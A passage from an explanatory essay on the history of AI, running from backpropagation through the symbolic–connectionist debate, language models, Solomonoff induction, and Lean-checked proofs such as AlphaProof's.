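In the backward pass, the output unit's error signal is the error times the slope, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Each hidden unit's signal is 0.125 times its weight to the output unit times its own slope, which gives 0.03125 for the first and −0.03125 for the second. The correction to any weight is the receiving unit's signal times the value that came through the connection.

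| Connection | Old weight | Correction | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 to output | 1 | 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 | 1.0625 |
| Hidden 2 to output | −1 | 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 | −0.9375 |
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 0 | 0.03125 × 1 = 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 0 | −0.03125 × 1 = −0.03125 | −0.03125 |
| Input 2 to either hidden unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the new weights, the output is about 0.52, slightly closer to 1. The correction turns the second hidden unit down, because it was lowering the output, and turns the first one up. If both hidden units had started with the same weights, they would always have received the same corrections, so training starts from random weights.

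Backpropagation also takes little computation. Testing each weight separately would take one run of the network per weight, whereas a backward pass corrects all of them with about as much computation as a few forward runs.

In the 1986 paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network on 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees, such as who is whose aunt. Some hidden units learned to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, though nobody had given the network either concept.

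### "AI is dead"

More than two thousand people came to San Diego in June 1987 for the first international conference on neural networks. Zhong Yixin (钟义信), of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, writes in *神经网络：历史、现状与未来* ("Neural Networks: History, Present and Future") that the organisers declared AI dead and wished neural networks a long life. Soon afterwards someone predicted that the research would matter more than the wartime work on the atomic bomb.

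Zhong attributes the slogan to an old grievance and a wish for attention. Zhong's explanation of the earlier decline starts with the difficulty of imitating the brain, which required knowledge of its wiring that nobody had and more components than engineers could connect. Zhong also gives Minsky's influence a part in the decline, and credits the networks' return to new designs, learning algorithms and large-scale integrated circuits. The point about circuits is only half right. Bell Labs did develop special neural network chips, but general-purpose computing power mattered in the end.

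Zhong also wrote that the new networks were still tiny compared with the brain, that each could perform only one task, and that they processed the form of information without its meaning. Nick's 1992 paper dates from the same period, when researchers were hopeful but many problems remained unsolved.

The second decline came soon. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge (2022) writes that the connectionist boom deflated in the 1990s. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others had successfully trained networks to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 the company NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques. But there are only ten digits, and harder tasks needed more layers. In the worked example, the error signal shrank by a factor of four when passing back through a single hidden layer. With weights of about 1, ten such layers would reduce it to less than a millionth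 of its original size, and the earliest layers would barely learn. Rival methods such as support vector machines, which have a single best solution that a computer can find reliably, did as well or better on the small datasets then available.

In language processing, the symbolic school lost to statistical methods before neural networks could compete. At IBM in the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group gave up writing grammar rules for speech recognition and instead estimated from a large amount of text how likely each word is to follow another. Much of the text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. Haigh dates the victory of statistical methods over hand-written rules to about 1992 and stresses that neural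 networks did not cause it. A history with only two schools has trouble explaining this change, because the statistical methods belonged to neither.

### ImageNet and the path to language models

In Haigh's view, neural networks were marginal until the 2010s. A few groups kept working on them, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Bengio's in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Hinton had left the United States partly because he opposed computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, so personalities and politics affected where the revival took place.

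The progress of neural networks became hard to ignore in 2012, at the annual ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which did not use a deep network, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, but one network alone had an error rate of about 18 per cent. It had eight layers of adjustable weights, with 60 million weights in total, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error on first guesses by about two percentage points, so the extension to many layers was not sterile.

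Winston thought the computers made this possible, while Havenlon Labs (2026) argues in the Chinese essay *人工智能八十年进化史* ("Eighty Years of AI Evolution") that algorithms, data and computing power all crossed a threshold at the same time. The 2012 result doesn't show which view is right, because Krizhevsky and colleagues changed all three at once. Besides the graphics cards and the photographs, they used units whose slope is 1 whenever they are active, which keeps the error signal from shrinking as fast.

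A 2010 experiment is more telling. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano trained plain networks with ordinary backpropagation on a graphics card, using distorted copies of the training digits as extra data. Their error rate of 0.35 per cent on the standard test of handwritten digits was a record. Nothing in the learning method was new, so for that task at least, the field had lacked hardware and data. Recognising photographs probably required the new ideas as well.

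Neural networks had similar success with language within a few years. At first researchers mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. An error signal from the five-hundredth word has to travel back through hundreds of steps to reach the first, and it tends to fade, as it does in a network with many layers. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which relies on a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network computes how relevant every other word in view is and mixes in information from each in proportion to its relevance. Any two words are therefore one step apart. The network can also process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics cards.

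OpenAI built its GPT models on this design. Mucci, Finio and Downie (2024), in *The history of AI*, date the first to 2018 and GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, to 2020. GPT-3 had nearly 3,000 times as many weights as the ImageNet winner. It could do a wide range of language tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, so Zhong's complaint that each network could do only one task no longer applied. For ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI also trained the model on people's judgements of which answers were better, and gave it an interface that anyone could use.

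The basic task is still the one Jelinek's group worked on, predicting the next word. In 1977, the linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. The standard puzzle at the time was a pair of sentences, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them correctly, a program has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Nobody managed to write down enough such facts, but a large language model learns this one from its training text.

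## What Nick credits to each school and expects from the future

The first two editions of Nick's history came out before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The third edition came out after it, as did *Turing Understood* (2024) and the paper *What Is Computation?* (2026). In the paper's abstract, Nick writes about what any machine could do, whichever school built it, and mentions neither symbolic AI nor neural networks.

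Nick again treats the Church–Turing thesis as a consensus. His evidence is that several very different definitions of computation, including Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Emil Post's systems for rewriting symbols, turned out to be mathematically equivalent to Turing's. He adds that a stronger formulation implies that "intelligence is reducible to Turing machines". This matches the version Gödel rejected, which appears in Nick's 2023 essay. Nick states only what the formulation implies, so he isn't committed to believing it.

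He also discusses a stronger version of the thesis, that a Turing machine can imitate any physical computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. A job of n steps might take it n³ steps, but not 2ⁿ. Quantum computers challenge this version because they could factor large numbers in a polynomial number of steps, which no known method for ordinary computers can do. They don't contradict the original thesis, since a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time.

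Nick describes how he expects knowledge to advance but gives no date. In his view, the theory of computation sets the boundaries for thinking about almost any problem. Some people do engineering within those boundaries, others test whether they will stretch, and the argument over whether "machine = man" stimulates progress. He repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's advice that philosophers should learn some of the theory, and would like schools to teach it as they teach mathematics and physics.

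If intelligence is reducible to a Turing machine, then some program has it. Symbolic researchers try to find that program by writing it, and connectionists by training it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a trained language model as one particular Turing machine. The model picks each word using numbers that look random but come from a deterministic formula. Conversely, *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) gives a construction in which a large enough language model simulates a Turing machine with limited tape.

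### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, who took 175 pages of notes at Dartmouth, worked out how an ideal learner would find the program. In his theory, published in full in 1964, the learner considers every possible program at once.

1. Write each program as a string of bits for a universal machine, which can run any program.
2. Give a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves its weight.
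3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
4. Predict the next symbol according to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it.

If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, the probability that the next symbol is a equals M(xa)/M(x). Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them, a 10-bit program that repeats 01 for ever and a 16-bit program that prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program has 2⁶ = 64 times the weight, so the learner predicts 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98 per cent. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out.

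Solomonoff proved that this learner's total error is limited on any source that a program can describe. Over an endless sequence, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest such program. But no computer can run the method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet printed its next symbol ever will.

Language models also predict what comes next, and training rewards them for compressing text. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/8, an ideal code based on the model needs 3 bits for that word, and training reduces the total number of bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* therefore treats them as approximating Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this and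 holds that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", the construction of explicit models. *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* is by a theoretical computer scientist who had co-written a paper supporting the Solomonoff view but had still seen no convincing empirical evidence for it before starting a one-week test.

The task is the same, but training adjusts the weights of one network and never compares programs by length. Solomonoff's learner fits neither school well, because it learns a set of explicit programs entirely from data.

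### Has learning at scale settled the contest?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made the best-known case for general methods over built-in knowledge in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the program. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

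Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computing, learning and search. Search has been part of symbolic AI since the Logic Theorist, which used it to find proofs. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second and was not a neural network. The essay's argument is against hand-written knowledge, so it doesn't rule out symbolic programs that rely on search. Sutton also doesn't regard language models as a clean example. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people wrote rather than from their own experience.

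Hand-written knowledge has been tested longest on common sense. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is a collection of everyday facts in a logical language. Xu and Zhou (2025), in *Symbolism and Connectionism*, count about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million pieces of knowledge in it by 2017. So many facts inevitably contradict one another, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Lenat's team therefore divided the facts into more than 20,000 "microtheories", some 50 levels deep. This made contradictions manageable, but the program now has to choose the right microtheories for each question.

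Xu and Zhou illustrate the difficulty with a question from the computer scientist Hector Levesque: could a crocodile run a steeplechase? No encyclopaedia article on crocodiles mentions steeplechases. The answer could be added as a fact, but the same question arises about chickens, flies and table tennis, and covering 1,000 animals and 1,000 activities would take a million facts. A program could save space by treating everything absent from its database as false, but it would then conclude that ostriches can't jump hurdles. ChatGPT sensibly answers that a crocodile can't run for long or jump, and that it moves by crawling on its belly. Xu and Zhou point out that this answer is not strictly a deduction, because its conclusion would not follow if its sentences were translated into logic.

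They conclude that connectionism will dominate research on common sense for some time, and that symbolic methods can help reduce its errors. They submitted the article in August 2024 and drew their evidence from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their prediction about connectionism is, if anything, more secure now.

Many researchers nevertheless expect networks to need symbolic help. In late 2025, Jones reported in the *Nature* article *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought the systems would need a lot of symbolic AI. The survey only shows what researchers believe, and the majority opinion in the field was wrong about layered networks.

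A similar view is common in China. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards the Third Generation of Artificial Intelligence"), Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang (2020), of Tsinghua University, argue that each school imitates the mind from only one side, and that AI has to combine the two to become explainable, robust and safe. They wrote just after GPT-3 appeared. Language models have since become far more capable with little symbolic machinery inside them, which weakens the case that capability requires a combination. The argument from explainability has held up better. Xu and Zhou note that OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the individual units of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found reliable explanations for very few of them.

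Yann LeCun sides most completely with learning. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that "we learn everything. Intelligence really is about learning." He came to this view as a student, after reading a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that people are born with a capacity for language, and Jean Piaget, who thought they learn most of it.

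LeCun's own networks don't learn "everything". The perceptron that told T from L failed when the T moved down one row, because each cell had its own weight. LeCun's convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position, so a stroke produces the same response wherever it appears. The designer built this in, knowing that a letter stays the same letter when it moves, so the network doesn't have to learn it from examples. Sutton accepts built-in structure of this general kind but objects to building in knowledge of a particular subject. The success of learning at scale has settled that systems should learn facts rather than have people write them in, but people still supply some of the structure.

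### Does reliable reasoning need explicit symbols?

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Xu and Zhou describe a common remedy, which is to ask several times and take the most frequent answer. If each answer is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time. But voting does not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

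They also cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 per cent in March 2023 to 2.4 per cent in June. Every number in the test was prime. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton tried numbers that were not, they found that the model had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". The model had not lost an ability to identify primes, because it was not working out the answer in either month. A ten-line program that tries every possible divisor is always right, and a language model can write that program.

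Models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. Xu and Zhou report that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an early GPT-3 model's score by 16.3 percentage points and InstructGPT's by 61. InstructGPT is a later model trained partly on computer code, and they suspect that models pick up patterns of reasoning from code, where every symbol has an exact meaning. The comparison can't establish this, because InstructGPT had also learned to follow instructions.

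A long argument can be unreliable even when every step is written out. If each step independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, an argument of 100 steps is right only 37 per cent of the time. In *Exploring the Inference Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang Liying describes the models' inference as pattern matching on the surface of language and recommends adding rules of logic and external standards for judging the result.

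The proof checker Lean supplies such a standard for mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the triumph of Martin Davis's program in 1954, goes roughly like this:

1. Since a is even, a = k + k for some whole number k.
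2. Since b is even, b = m + m for some whole number m.
3. The number k + m, added to itself, gives a + b.

The kernel confirms step 3 using laws of arithmetic that others have already proved in Lean. If a model proposes k × m instead, the check fails and the model can try again. So even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of including a correct proof, and nobody has to read the failed ones.

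The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad was already optimistic about Lean when automated reasoning had achieved little. In *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics*, he called it surprising that the technology had had almost no impact on mathematics. An early sign of change came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One was the hardest problem, which only five of about 600 contestants solved.

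AlphaProof combines methods from both schools. People first translated the Olympiad problems into Lean. A language model trained on millions of other problems then proposed steps, a search tried combinations of them, and Lean checked the results. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Connectionists can claim the model that proposed the steps, because it learned to do so from practice. Olympiad problems are new, so the model had no published solutions to copy. "Pattern matching" is a poor description of what it did, unless the term also covers much of what mathematicians do. The symbolic school can claim the language of the proofs, the library of definitions and theorems that the models build on, and the kernel, which applies explicit rules that people wrote and learns nothing.

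Lean lets people accept a proof without trusting its author. It is not what makes the proof true, and mathematicians established theorems without it for centuries. Its kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof.

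So reliable reasoning seems to need explicit symbols, though they can be on the page. A mathematician also uses notation and checks each line, but that doesn't mean the brain consists of written rules. This counts against the narrow form of Newell and Simon's hypothesis, in which the machine itself must run on symbols for concepts. Relying on formal checks also leaves a large gap, because most questions outside mathematics and programming have no kernel to check the answer.

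### What a few reversals can predict

Enthusiasm in the field has shifted at least four times: from early networks to symbolic AI, from expert systems to networks in the late 1980s, from networks to statistical methods in the 1990s, and to deep learning after 2012. Given four falls out of four, Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting from a short record, would give a probability of 5/6 that the next favourite will fall too. The rule doesn't predict when, and it assumes that the cases are alike, which these were not. Perceptrons lacked a way to train hidden units, expert systems cost too much to maintain, and the networks of the 1990s lacked data and computing power.

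*A dialectical view of the history of AI* replaces the pendulum with Hegel's scheme, in which a thesis meets its antithesis and the two merge at a higher level. Language models that write Lean proofs fit this scheme well, but almost any history can be made to fit in hindsight. The statistical methods that beat hand-written grammar also have no obvious place in it.

The causes of past reversals are a better guide to the future than their number. Anyone who forecasts that deep learning will stall should name an obstacle that more computing and data will not remove. The lack of a checker outside mathematics and programming is a serious candidate. Past loss of support is weak evidence that an idea is unsound. Olazaran showed how hard it is to reopen a closed controversy, yet a few small groups did reopen this one.

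The evidence for Nick's belief that opposing camps stimulate progress is mixed. To show what backpropagation could do, Rumelhart and colleagues tested it in 1986 on exclusive-or and parity, the problems Minsky and Papert had used against the perceptron. But the same quarrel had also helped keep most researchers away from layered networks for more than a decade.
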